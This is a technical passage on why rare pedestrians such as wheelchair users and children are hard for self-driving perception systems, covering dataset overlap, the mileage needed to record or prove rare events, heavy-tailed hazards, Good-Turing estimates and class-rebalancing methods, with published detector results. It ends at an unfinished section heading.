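The nuScenes team assigned each whole recording to either the training set or the test set, which reduced the risk of near-identical frames in both. But both sets still include some of the same streets. Fong and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of the validation and test samples lie within 5 meters of a training sample.

They defend the overlap by arguing that a robotaxi works in a fixed area. They consider it acceptable and even desirable for a network that detects people and vehicles to fit that area closely, though they discourage this for mapping. Their argument applies only to a company that operates solely in that area.

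When training and test data come from the same streets, testing can also miss an accidental correlation. Fong and colleagues describe a network meant to infer lane layout that relied on patterns on nearby buildings instead of the road. A pedestrian detector might similarly learn to associate people with one bus shelter. This would improve its score on test frames from the same shelter, and the error would appear only when someone stood where the recordings had never shown a person.

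Blurring faces for privacy may create another such pattern. The nuScenes team blurred faces with software and, to avoid unnecessary blurring, kept only the blurs that overlapped a labeled person or vehicle. A blurred patch in nuScenes therefore tends to coincide with a labeled object, but faces in live camera images are not blurred. The effect on a detector is probably small because a face covers few pixels at the resolution of these cameras.

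### Why dangerous encounters are hard to record

Researchers cannot ask a child to run in front of a moving car, so they depend on chance encounters, which are short. A child who runs out from between parked cars at 3 meters per second covers the 2 meters to the car's path in about 0.7 seconds. A camera records seven frames in that time, and annotators who label two frames per second would label one or two of them. The first labeled frame may show only the top of the child's head, and a rule that excludes barely visible objects could remove that label. A person who waits at a bus stop for a whole 20-second scene contributes 40 boxes, so a plain average over boxes gives that person 20 to 40 times as much weight as the child.

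Danger often comes from a combination of conditions, and each added condition leaves fewer examples. If night and rain occurred independently in nuScenes, about 2.3% of the frames would show a rainy night. At that rate, roughly one of 50 wheelchair appearances would be in those conditions, and a developer should expect none in which the person is also partly hidden behind a van. The real share of appearances on rainy nights is probably even lower, since wheelchair users may well avoid going out then.

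Filming children and disabled people also raises questions of consent. Passers-by have not agreed to appear in a public data set, and an unusual wheelchair could identify its user even if the face is blurred. Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025), in *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction*, chose thermal cameras partly because faces are hard to recognize in thermal images. They mounted eight cameras at an intersection and labeled 11,196 images, spread almost evenly over the four seasons. People with mobility aids were still heavily outnumbered, although the researchers had set out to record them. Thermal images also lack color and fine texture, so they cannot simply replace the missing images from a car's ordinary cameras.

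The people left out of the data are already at higher risk. Ni and colleagues cite a finding that wheelchair users' mortality in car-related accidents is 36% higher than that of standing pedestrians.

### Students in place of wheelchair users

Researchers can get around the consent problem by filming actors. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed graduate students at Polytechnique Montréal who volunteered to use wheelchairs, walkers and canes. None of the students needed a mobility aid in daily life. With approval from the university's ethics committee, the researchers recorded three sessions in a parking lot on one day, using a camera on a 4-meter pole. They labeled more than 28,000 images in nine categories, including a person alone in a wheelchair, a person pushing an empty one, and a cane user.

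They then trained seven detectors on the recordings. The average precision for each category varied widely between detectors:

| Category | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 34.9% | 72.2% |
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Cane user | 4.7% | 14.0% |

The detectors' higher scores on wheelchair users suggest that wheelchairs are not inherently hard to detect, at least when the training set contains many of them. Detectors scored badly on cane users largely because they confused cane users with other pedestrians. This confusion would mainly affect a car's prediction software, which might overestimate how fast a cane user walks.

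PMMA also has many labels from few people. In one of its two test clips, 7,770 boxes of cane users belong to three tracks, so the score for cane users depends on how three people looked. Tracking scores for cane users stayed below 10% in that clip. They were much better in the other clip, which came from a session that had also supplied training frames. Near-identical frames in the training and test data may explain part of the difference, but the camera was also in another position for that session and the clip contains fewer people, so the comparison can't isolate their effect.

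Replacing wheelchair users with students may distort the data, because the students probably sit, push and turn differently from someone who has used a wheelchair for years or has limited arm strength. The dataset contains only three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, so a network could learn to recognize those seven specific objects, and testing it on the same objects would not reveal the problem. The camera looked down from 4 meters on an area marked off with traffic cones, whereas a car's camera sits lower and parked vehicles block much of its view.

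These limits matter less for Liu and colleagues' purpose, which was to study pedestrians with fixed cameras. A carmaker that added PMMA to its training set to cover wheelchairs would also introduce the covariate shift. It would have to retest the detector on people without wheelchairs too, as after any change to the training set. Hiring people who use wheelchairs every day would make the posture and equipment more realistic, but the recordings would still lack dangerous encounters, since nobody could responsibly drive a car at the participants.

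## How many miles it takes to record a rare event

A company that wants to record a dangerous encounter with a wheelchair user has to keep driving until one happens. The number of miles this takes depends on how often such encounters occur per mile and on chance.

### Waiting for one event

Suppose an event happens on average once per 10 million miles, and a fleet drives 5 million miles a year. With *r* for the rate per mile and *M* for the miles driven, the expected count is *rM*, here half an event per year. A fleet cannot record half an event, so it is more useful to ask how likely it is to record none. The fleet gets through a single mile without the event with probability 1 − *r*, and through all *M* miles with probability (1 − *r*)^*M*. When *r* is small, this is almost exactly

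P(no event in *M* miles) = e^(−*rM*)

where e is about 2.718. With *rM* = 0.5 the result is 61%, so the fleet will probably finish the year without a recording. After five years, it still has an 8% chance of having none.

The formula is one case of the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of any particular count *k*:

P(*k* events) = e^(−*rM*) × (*rM*)^*k* / *k*!

The table applies it to the same event. The last column assumes a fleet that drives about 4 million miles a week; Waymo says it drives "millions of miles per week".

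| Goal | Miles needed | Time at 5 million miles a year | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of at least one recording | 6.9 million | 17 months | 13 days |
| 95% chance of at least one | 30 million | 6 years | 8 weeks |
| 95% chance of at least ten | 157 million | 31 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 recordings on average | 10 billion | 2,000 years | 50 years |

To have a 95% chance of recording an event at least once, a fleet must drive three times the average distance between events, because the chance of recording none over that distance is e^(−3), or about 5%. If the event happens once every 10 million miles on average, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will record ten on average, but has a 46% chance of recording fewer. Developers want far more than ten recordings, because a network learns little from a handful of examples among millions. This problem is known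 as the curse of rarity.

The table also assumes that the company keeps every recording. If the cars' triggers save only one in five of these encounters, the company needs 150 million miles of driving instead of 30 million.

The formula treats events as independent, but many come in clusters. Koopman mentions students who run across a busy road from their bus a few minutes before class. Suppose such events still average one per 10 million miles but come in groups of five. The fleet then meets a group only once per 50 million miles, and its chance of recording nothing in a year rises from 61% to 90%. If it does meet a group, it gets five recordings of the same street on the same morning.

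### How conditions multiply

An event this rare need not contain anything exotic. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, that 1 encounter in 5 happens at night and 1 in 20 in rain, and that in 1 in 50 the person starts from behind a parked car. These figures are illustrative. If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply:

1/10,000 × 1/5 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/50,000,000

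A car that passes five pedestrians per mile would meet a wheelchair user every 2,000 miles, one at night every 10,000 miles, and one on a rainy night every 200,000 miles. Adding the parked car raises the interval to 10 million miles, as in the example above.

The conditions are often not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can make the combination seem more or less common than it is. The correct rule is to multiply the probability of the first condition by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If wheelchair users avoid rain, perhaps only 1 in 60 of their night-time encounters is in rain instead of 1 in 20, and the combination becomes three times as rare. But wheelchair users who have to enter the road where a driveway lowers the curb may start from behind a parked car more often than other pedestrians do. If the share is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 50,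 the combination becomes five times as common. A developer can check pairs of conditions against the fleet's logs, but the logs will contain almost no cases of all four together.

Waymo has published a count for a much broader group of events. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of the company's driving logs for "long-tail" situations, including difficult encounters with pedestrians, construction zones and furniture on the road. Automated filters flagged 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of the flagged material, leaving 0.03% of all miles, or roughly one in 3,000. A large fleet can easily collect situations this rare. The count may be too low, though, because the filters relied on labels from detection and tracking software and might not have flagged a pedestrian that the software missed.

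### A hundred kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

The discussion so far applies to events the developer already knows to look for. Unknown hazards are harder to plan for, and the usual method is to drive until something goes wrong, fix the problem and keep driving. How well this works depends on how many different things can go wrong.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first car meets 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second meets 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Each car drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Engineers then fix every fault that appeared.

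Both test logs contain about 1,000 surprises. In the first, each kind appears about ten times, and the chance that a given kind never appears is e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. Fixing the 100 faults therefore eliminates nearly all of that car's surprises. In the second log, almost every surprise is of a different kind. The engineers fix about 1,000 faults, but 99% of the kinds have not appeared yet, so the car now encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

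In general, if kind *i* occurs at rate *r*ᵢ per mile, the rate that remains after *M* miles and perfect fixes is

remaining rate = sum over all kinds of *r*ᵢ × e^(−*r*ᵢ*M*)

Applied to the two cars, it gives these average distances between surprises:

| Test miles before the fixes | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.7 million miles | 1.001 million miles |
| 1 billion | 22 billion miles | 1.01 million miles |
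| 10 billion | practically no surprises left | 1.11 million miles |
| 100 billion | practically no surprises left | 2.7 million miles |

The second car has a heavy tail, meaning it faces so many different rare events that together they carry a large share of the risk. Koopman calls the resulting limit a testing ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, also from 2018, he concludes that a simple drive/fail/fix process might never make cars acceptably safe, and that they will also need to detect unfamiliar situations.

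The ceiling matters for ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a component failure. Developers following it find the events that trigger such hazards, fix the causes and repeat. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that with a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost more than anyone can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

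Koopman's example assumes that all kinds of surprise are equally common, but real ones are not. Suppose that half of the surprises come from 100 common kinds and the other half from 100,000 rare ones. The first billion miles of testing remove nearly all the common kinds and double the distance between surprises to 2 million miles. The second billion increases that distance by only about 1%. A company that extrapolated from its first billion miles would badly overestimate how much further testing could achieve.

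The example also assumes that every fix works. If one fix in five fails, the first car ends up encountering a surprise every 5 million miles instead of every 22 billion. Even a short list of hazards therefore stays dangerous when retraining is unreliable, as it was with Waymo's cars and school buses.

A third assumption, that each fix eliminates only the kind of surprise that prompted it, makes the result too pessimistic. A network that has learned to recognize one person in a bulky costume may recognize others too. If each fix also eliminated 99 related kinds, the second car's 100,000 kinds would behave like 1,000, and after a billion miles it would go 2.7 million miles between surprises. With 999 related kinds per fix, it would do as well as the first car. The number of kinds therefore depends on both what happens in the street and how the network generalizes, so a better network could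 make a heavy tail manageable.

### Whether road events have a heavy tail

Koopman titled his 2018 slide on the real world "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)"; the question mark is his. In 2026 he expects a heavy tail but still says only that it "might be" too heavy to deal with by collecting rare events. He supports this mostly with a long list of odd situations, including Halloween, foot races and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. The list makes it plausible that there are very many kinds of rare event, but it gives no rates, which would be needed to estimate how much of the risk they account for together.

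Abrecht and colleagues call the conditions a perception network meets "long- and potentially even heavy-tailed", and add that a rare case need not be difficult, even if the network never trained on it. A car could keep meeting new situations and handle most of them well, in which case a count of unusual scenes would exaggerate the danger.

There is measured evidence of heavy tails in how vehicles move. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and the likely spread around that prediction. They then measured how far the real acceleration departed from the prediction, in units of the predicted standard deviation. They used recordings of human drivers and automated cars from the United States, Europe and China. If the departures followed a bell curve,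 about 1 in 1.7 million would exceed five standard deviations. The observed share was on average about 70,000 times what the bell curve predicts. A power law fitted far better:

δ = (1 + *s*/*a*)^(1/*k*)

Here δ is the share of departures larger than *s* standard deviations, *a* sets the scale, and *k* is a negative number that controls how quickly the share falls as *s* increases. For Waymo's cars, *a* = 4.111 and *k* = −0.230, so about 3% of departures exceed five standard deviations.

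Some of that excess probably comes from errors in the predictions. In any distribution, at most 4% of values can lie more than five true standard deviations from the mean. But the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to one set of automated cars, MicroSimACC, puts 21% of the departures beyond five standard deviations, so the network's predicted average must be wrong or its predicted spread too small. Extreme maneuvers may well still be much more common than a bell curve implies, which matters for traffic simulation. The result covers only acceleration, so it doesn't show whether there are 100 kinds of dangerous encounters with pedestrians or 100,000.

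### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A company can get some idea of which of Koopman's two cars it has from its own records. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. It estimates the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared:

unseen probability ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of observations)

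Suppose a company has logged 1,000 unusual encounters with pedestrians and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is then estimated at 60/1,000, or about 6%. The reasoning is that if one encounter were removed from the log at random, there would be a 6% chance that the remaining log had no other example of its kind, in which case the removed encounter would have counted as new.

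The estimate differs greatly between Koopman's two cars. After a billion miles, the first car's log of 1,000 surprises contains almost no kinds that appear only once, so the estimate is close to zero. The second car's log contains about 990 such kinds, so the estimate is 99%. The difference is already clear after 100 million miles and about 100 surprises, when the estimates are roughly 37% and 99.9%. A company could therefore learn fairly early whether fixing faults one by one is a workable approach.

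The estimate fails if engineers fix each fault the first time it appears. No fault would then recur, so every kind in the log would have occurred only once, and the estimate would be 100% for either car. To avoid this, the company could replay all its recordings through the same version of the software, or count unusual situations whether or not the car handled them well. It would also have to start a new log in each new city, where the mix of events is different.

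The estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen events. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results on the method concern this total, called the "missing mass", and don't show how likely each unseen event is. An unseen 6% could be one fairly common hazard that the company has been lucky to avoid, or thousands of very rare ones. Targeted recording would quickly reduce the unseen share in the first case but barely change it in the second.

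The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides events into kinds. A single category for "pedestrian with an umbrella" will soon contain several examples. If the log instead separates umbrellas by color, time of day and how much of the person they hide, most categories will contain one example or none, and the estimate will rise even though the recordings are the same.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, showed this with motion sensors worn on the body. They sorted 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, then into 78 that also included intensity of movement. The share of probability in poorly covered categories rose as the categories became finer. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions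 sorted by diagnosis, and they take the agreement as a sign that the problem is general. It may have more to do with sorting a small sample into many categories. Their measure does have one advantage over the basic estimate for training data, which is that a developer can choose how many examples, say five or 500, a category needs before it counts as covered.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) sorted 9,841 three-second scenes from German highways into different numbers of categories. A simulation then drew scenes at random until every category had appeared, including an invented one of fixed rarity. The table gives the number of draws needed to be 95% certain of drawing every category.

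| Categories | New category is 1 scene in 1,000 | New category is 1 scene in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The rarest category determines how many draws are needed. In the last column, the rarest category is always the invented one, and the results are close to the 300,000 draws that the Poisson formula gives for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 event. In the middle column, dividing the scenes more finely creates categories that are rarer than the invented one. The jump to about 30,000 draws would be expected if some category contained only one of the 9,841 scenes.

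These numbers do not apply directly to real driving, because Roßberg and colleagues had balanced the scenes so that lane keeping, lane changes to the left and lane changes to the right each made up about a third. Their software also assigned each scene to the nearest existing category, so it would have put a new kind of scene in an old category. Useful categories for a pedestrian detector would group people whom the network treats alike, but a developer seldom knows in advance who those people are.

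### Driving to prove safety

The formula for the chance of recording nothing also gives the distance a car must drive without a serious crash before anyone can conclude that such crashes are rare. Koopman and Wagner calculated this distance in their 2016 slides, using New York's taxis as the standard. The city's 13,437 medallion taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. To show that it is at least as safe, a self-driving fleet would need to drive the following distances without any such crash.

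| Test miles without a critical crash | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 122.8 million | 60% |
| 308.5 million | 90% |
| 401.4 million | 95% |
| 617.1 million | 99% |

The confidence is 95% because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the taxis would have a 5% chance of driving 401.4 million miles without a critical crash (e^(−401.4/134) = 0.05). One crash would raise the requirement to about 636 million miles. Koopman and Wagner call even the figures in the table optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the test driving is representative and that crashes occur independently.

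*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organization RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. It compares self-driving cars with all American drivers, who in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| With no failures, a rate no higher than human drivers' (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
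| The car's own rate, to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

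Ten years later, part of this has become feasible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. This improvement is much larger than 20%, so it takes fewer miles to establish. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety needed only about 50 million miles to find a 68% lower rate of police-reportable crashes. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

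The assumption of 100 cars is out of date. In an online discussion among safety engineers that Chambers (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones called the 400 years "just silly", since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking about evidence before approval, when 100,000 cars are not yet on the road. He prefers to ask how much a given number of safe miles should add to engineers' earlier confidence, and in his experience the answer depends heavily on how confident they already were.

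Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raised problems that a larger fleet doesn't solve. Software updates, perhaps weekly, and changes in the surroundings may each invalidate the miles already driven. The human crash rate varies with many factors, so a company can choose a flattering comparison. A low average can also hide risk concentrated on particular people.

The first of these objections shows why miles driven to collect examples differ from miles driven to prove safety, though both run into the billions. A recording of a wheelchair user made in 2022 can still help train the software of 2026, at least if the cameras are similar, but a safe mile driven in 2022 is evidence mainly about the software of 2022. And since crash statistics cover only outcomes, a company can show that its cars seldom injure anyone without having recorded most of the rare events that could cause them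 to fail.

A good overall record also would not reveal a gap in the training data that affects few people. Waymo's cars have had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, as in the example above, and faces the same risk as anyone else, human drivers would have injured an average of 0.009 wheelchair users over that distance. A fleet that injured wheelchair users 20 times as often would still have an 83% chance of having injured none.

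## What training does with a few examples among millions

Suppose a company has driven far enough to collect 500 labeled wheelchair users among 1,000,000 labeled pedestrians. Training lowers the average loss, and wheelchair users supply only 0.05% of the terms in that average. Their share of the loss is larger if the network does badly on them. If each wheelchair user adds a loss of 2.3 and everyone else adds 0.11, wheelchair users account for about 1% of the total. Reducing their loss to 0.11 would lower the average only about as much as a 1% improvement on people on foot, for whom the network has about 2,000 times as many examples.

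### Noisy steps

After each small random batch of examples, the optimization program adjusts the network using a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to lower the loss on that batch. A batch with 100 pedestrians has about a 5% chance of including a wheelchair user. In about 19 of 20 batches, the gradient reflects only people on foot. In the remaining one, a single wheelchair user makes up 1% of the batch, 20 times the true share. These errors even out over thousands of batches, but the gradient from any single batch is a poor estimate of what would help with wheelchair users.

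Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, stated the problem as a theorem. They divide all examples into a rare, safety-critical set *B* and an ordinary set *A*. With *Y* for the gradient from one random example, they assume that ordinary gradients cancel out on average:

E[*Y* × 1_*A*] = 0

Here 1_*A* equals 1 for an ordinary example and 0 for a rare one. There are then two ways to estimate the gradient from a batch: average the gradients of all the examples, or set the ordinary ones to zero first. Both give the right answer on average, but the ordinary examples add noise to the first estimate. If squared gradients are typically as large for rare examples as for ordinary ones, then

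variance using all examples ≥ 10^*r* × variance using only rare ones, where *r* = −log₁₀ P(*B*)

For the 500 wheelchair users, *r* is 3.3 and the factor is 2,000. For an event that makes up one example in a million, the factor is a million. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential. It is exponential in *r*, but *r* is itself a logarithm, so the factor is just 1/P(*B*).

A pedestrian detector is unlikely to satisfy both assumptions at once. Early in training, the network learns much from people on foot, so their gradients do not cancel. Later those gradients roughly cancel, but by then the network makes larger errors on wheelchair users than on people on foot, so the gradients from wheelchair users are larger too. If they are ten times as large, the factor drops from 2,000 to about 20. Liu and Feng say they need the assumptions mainly to keep the proof simple. A detector also needs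 ordinary examples, because a network trained only on wheelchair users would not learn to tell them apart from anything else.

Engineers have long dealt with a simpler problem, class imbalance, in which some classes have many more examples than others. Ma and colleagues calculated that the most common of 18 classes in nuScenes has 1,670 times as many labels as the least common. According to Liu and Feng, the usual corrections work for ratios up to about 1,000, while ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million. They cite Kalra and Paddock's work on crash rates per mile for the larger number, so it seems to describe events rather than kinds of object. Adults outnumber wheelchair users in nuScenes by about 400 to 1, which is within the range of the usual corrections, but a wheelchair user who rolls out from behind a van at night is much rarer.

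Liu and Feng point out that a safer car gets into fewer dangerous encounters, so it has less to learn from as it improves. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), they also explained that training a car to avoid crashes requires recordings of near misses, in which the car did the right thing, as well as recordings of crashes. A count of labels would not reveal either difficulty. Unlike Koopman, they do not think it matters much whether the distribution has a heavy tail, since even one kind of event is hard to learn if it is rare enough.

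### A harsher estimate from Mobileye

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, published by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue that the amount of training needed grows with the square of rarity. In their simplified model, 90% of the examples are of one common kind and have two equally correct answers, such as passing a parked van or waiting behind it. Each recording shows only the answer its driver happened to choose. Each rare example has one correct answer.

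After *T* training steps, a rare example with probability *p* has pushed its parameter in the right direction about *pT* times. Meanwhile the coin-toss answers to the common examples have pushed the same parameter back and forth at random. Random pushes partly cancel, so they add up only to about √(*T*/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is

*pT* / √(*T*/*d*) = *p*√(*Td*)

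To keep this ratio constant, *T* has to grow as 1/*p*². An example half as common therefore needs four times as many steps, although twice as many would be enough for it to appear equally often in training. For a tail of rare examples, the increase in data depends on how heavy the tail is. Halving the share of situations that the network has not learned takes 16 times as much data with a moderate tail and 1,024 times as much with a heavier one.

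Mobileye has a commercial interest in this result, which counts against learning to drive purely by imitation, and the article ends with a link to the company's own way around the problem. Readers can check the derivation in an appendix, but two of its assumptions fit pedestrian detection poorly. A driver may have several good options, but the correct label for a person on foot is nearly always "pedestrian", so common examples should produce less of this noise. The model also allows rare examples to have arbitrary answers, so that learning one does not help with the next, whereas real networks carry over some of what they learn. The square law is more useful as a warning about the worst case than as a forecast for detectors.

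### How a shortcut fills the gap

A network trained on few examples of wheelchair users still produces an output when one appears, based on what it learned from common cases. If it relies on an accidental correlation, such as the one between pedestrians and visible legs, researchers call this shortcut learning.

The loss favors such a shortcut. With a loss of −ln *p*, each example pushes the network's score with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose a network that relies on legs gives people on foot a *p* of 0.98 and a wheelchair user 0.1. The wheelchair user pushes against the reliance on legs with a strength of 0.9, while the 1,999 people on foot for every wheelchair user push the other way with 0.02 each, or 40 in total. These pushes balance only once *p* for people on foot reaches about 0.9995. Learning to recognize wheels as well would resolve the conflict, but it would help with only one example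 in 2,000.

A network can also use how common a class is as a shortcut. The nuScenes labels include about 101 adults per child. If a blurry figure's appearance is 20 times more likely for a child than for an adult, the odds that it is a child are still only 20 to 101, or a 17% chance. Answering "adult" will be right five times out of six. This minimizes errors over the training set, but it is a bad way to predict who might run into the road.

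Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they examined how a detector labeled rare pedestrians. The most common wrong label was "adult". However, they counted any detection within 2 meters of the object, so some of these were probably correct detections of parents standing beside a child or pushing a stroller.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers can correct the imbalance by showing rare examples more often. In oversampling, the chance of drawing an example from class *c*, which has *n*_*c* examples, is

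P(*c*) = *n*_*c*^*a* / (sum of *n*_*j*^*a* over all classes *j*)

With *a* = 1 the classes keep their natural proportions, and with *a* = 0 they all appear equally often. For 500 wheelchair users and 200,000 adults, roughly the nuScenes counts, equal sampling uses each wheelchair image 400 times as often as each adult image. This repetition makes the wheelchair images easy for the network to memorize. The network also learns that wheelchair users are common, so it detects more of them where there are none.

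Inverse-frequency weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss instead. With *N* examples in *K* classes, the weight is

*w*_*c* = *N* / (*K* × *n*_*c*)

Weighting the loss can also make each wheelchair user count 400 times as much as an adult. On average this has the same effect as equal sampling, but wheelchair users still appear rarely during training, and each one's gradient is multiplied by 400. A single mislabeled wheelchair user can then move the parameters a large step in the wrong direction.

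Yin Cui and colleagues proposed a milder version in 2019, called class-balanced weighting. They reasoned that each additional example is more likely to repeat something the earlier ones already covered. The effective number of examples is

*E*_*n* = (1 − *b*^*n*) / (1 − *b*)

and the weight is 1/*E*_*n*. The developer chooses *b*, a number between 0 and 1. With *b* = 0.9999, the formula treats each class as if it contained 10,000 different things to see, so 200,000 adults count as 10,000 and 500 wheelchair users as 488.

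| *b* | Effective number for 500 | Effective number for 200,000 | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 394 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.9999 | 488 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 0.99999 | 499 | 86,466 | 173 |
| Approaching 1 (inverse frequency) | 500 | 200,000 | 400 |

The result depends heavily on *b*, and the formula treats every image as an independent sample. If the 500 images show only 12 people, they contain far less variety than 488 independent examples would.

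Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, ignores class counts and gives more weight to whatever the network finds difficult:

focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^*γ* × ln *p*

With the common setting *γ* = 2, an easy pedestrian with *p* = 0.9 contributes 0.001 to the loss and a difficult one with *p* = 0.1 contributes 1.87. The difficult one counts about 1,800 times as much, compared with 22 times under the ordinary loss. Focal loss can therefore help wheelchair users even if annotators labeled them only as "pedestrian". But it also gives more weight to labeling errors and to distant people whom no detector could recognize.

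Logit adjustment corrects for how common each class is. If *π*_*c* is the share of class *c* in the training set,

adjusted score = score − *τ* × ln *π*_*c*

where *τ* is usually 1. For the blurry figure above, the adjustment removes the factor of 101 and raises the chance of "child" from 17% to 95%. Developers can apply it after training, at almost no cost. They pay in false labels. If the adjusted detector recognizes 90% of children and mistakes 5% of adults for children, only about 15% of the people it calls children will be children. A car could tolerate that, since it would merely be too careful around some adults. The adjustment is no help when the network has not learned any feature that distinguishes the two.

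All five methods change how much influence a company's existing recordings have on training. Giving 500 images of 12 people 400 times the weight adds no new people to the data. A large network can memorize those 12, and once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 400 changes little. All the methods except focal loss also require labels for the rare group. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* avoids this requirement by estimating how unusual an object is from the network's internal features instead of its label.

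### Results on children and strollers

Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, were the first to test detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes. They retrained CenterPoint, a standard lidar detector, and tested it on the data set's validation scenes. Average precision was 81.2 for adults and 0.1 for both children and strollers. CenterPoint already used focal loss, so that alone had not solved the problem. *Delving into the Pre-training Paradigm of Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a camera detector on all eight KITTI classes, with lower scores for classes that had fewer training examples.

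Peri and colleagues also tested oversampling rare objects for the first 15 passes through the training set, then switching to the natural mix for the last five to reduce false detections. CenterPoint's score on classes with fewer than 5,000 examples rose from 4.3 to 7.4, but its score on common classes fell from 77.1 to 73.8. PointPillars, another lidar detector, got worse on both rare and common classes. Ma and colleagues report that oversampling and pasting copies of objects into other scenes together work well for moderately rare classes, such as bicycles, but bring no significant gain for strollers.

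Peri and colleagues achieved more with other changes. They replaced CenterPoint's separate output layers for groups of similar classes with one shared set. They also trained it to give each object three labels, such as "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that features learned from adults could help it detect children. They then discarded any lidar detection without a camera detection nearby. The table shows average precision for their system and two successors that combine lidar with stronger camera detectors.

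| System | Adult | Child | Stroller | Common classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint with shared output layers | 86.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| The same with three labels and camera filter (Peri and colleagues) | 86.6 | 5.3 | 31.6 | 77.1 | 9.4 |
| FOMO-3D, 2025 | 90.7 | 29.8 | 40.1 | 79.9 | 27.6 |
| Late fusion with the camera detector Co-DINO (Ma and colleagues) | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 80.7 | 29.2 |

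None of these gains reduced performance on common classes. In Ma and colleagues' system, adding Co-DINO raised the rare-class score from 4.3 to 16.9, and training it on additional images raised the score to 23.5. The score rose another 5.7 points when they made the two sensors' confidence scores comparable and combined them with a tuned correction for class frequency, a method related to logit adjustment. Better sensor information and more images therefore helped more than rebalancing.

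Systems earn higher scores by filtering out false detections, but the filtering can put a real pedestrian at risk. When the camera detector finds nothing at the position of a lidar detection, Ma and colleagues multiply the lidar confidence by 0.4. If lidar detected a wheelchair user with a confidence of 0.6, this would lower it to 0.24, and a car with a threshold of 0.3 would ignore the detection. The system also deletes camera detections that lidar does not confirm. In the researchers' examples of failure, this removed heavily hidden cars that the camera had found. The system could delete the detection of a child half hidden behind a parked car in the same way.

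The improvement also depends on distance. For personal mobility devices, the late-fusion system scores 48.9 within 30 meters, compared with 6.1 for CCF, but both score zero beyond that. For children, the late-fusion system scores 37.0 within 30 meters and 1.5 beyond. The scores beyond 30 meters may be based on few examples. A car at 50 km/h can stop within 30 meters, but it covers that distance in 2.2 seconds, which leaves little time to predict what a child will do.

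### Whether pretrained models already know wheelchairs

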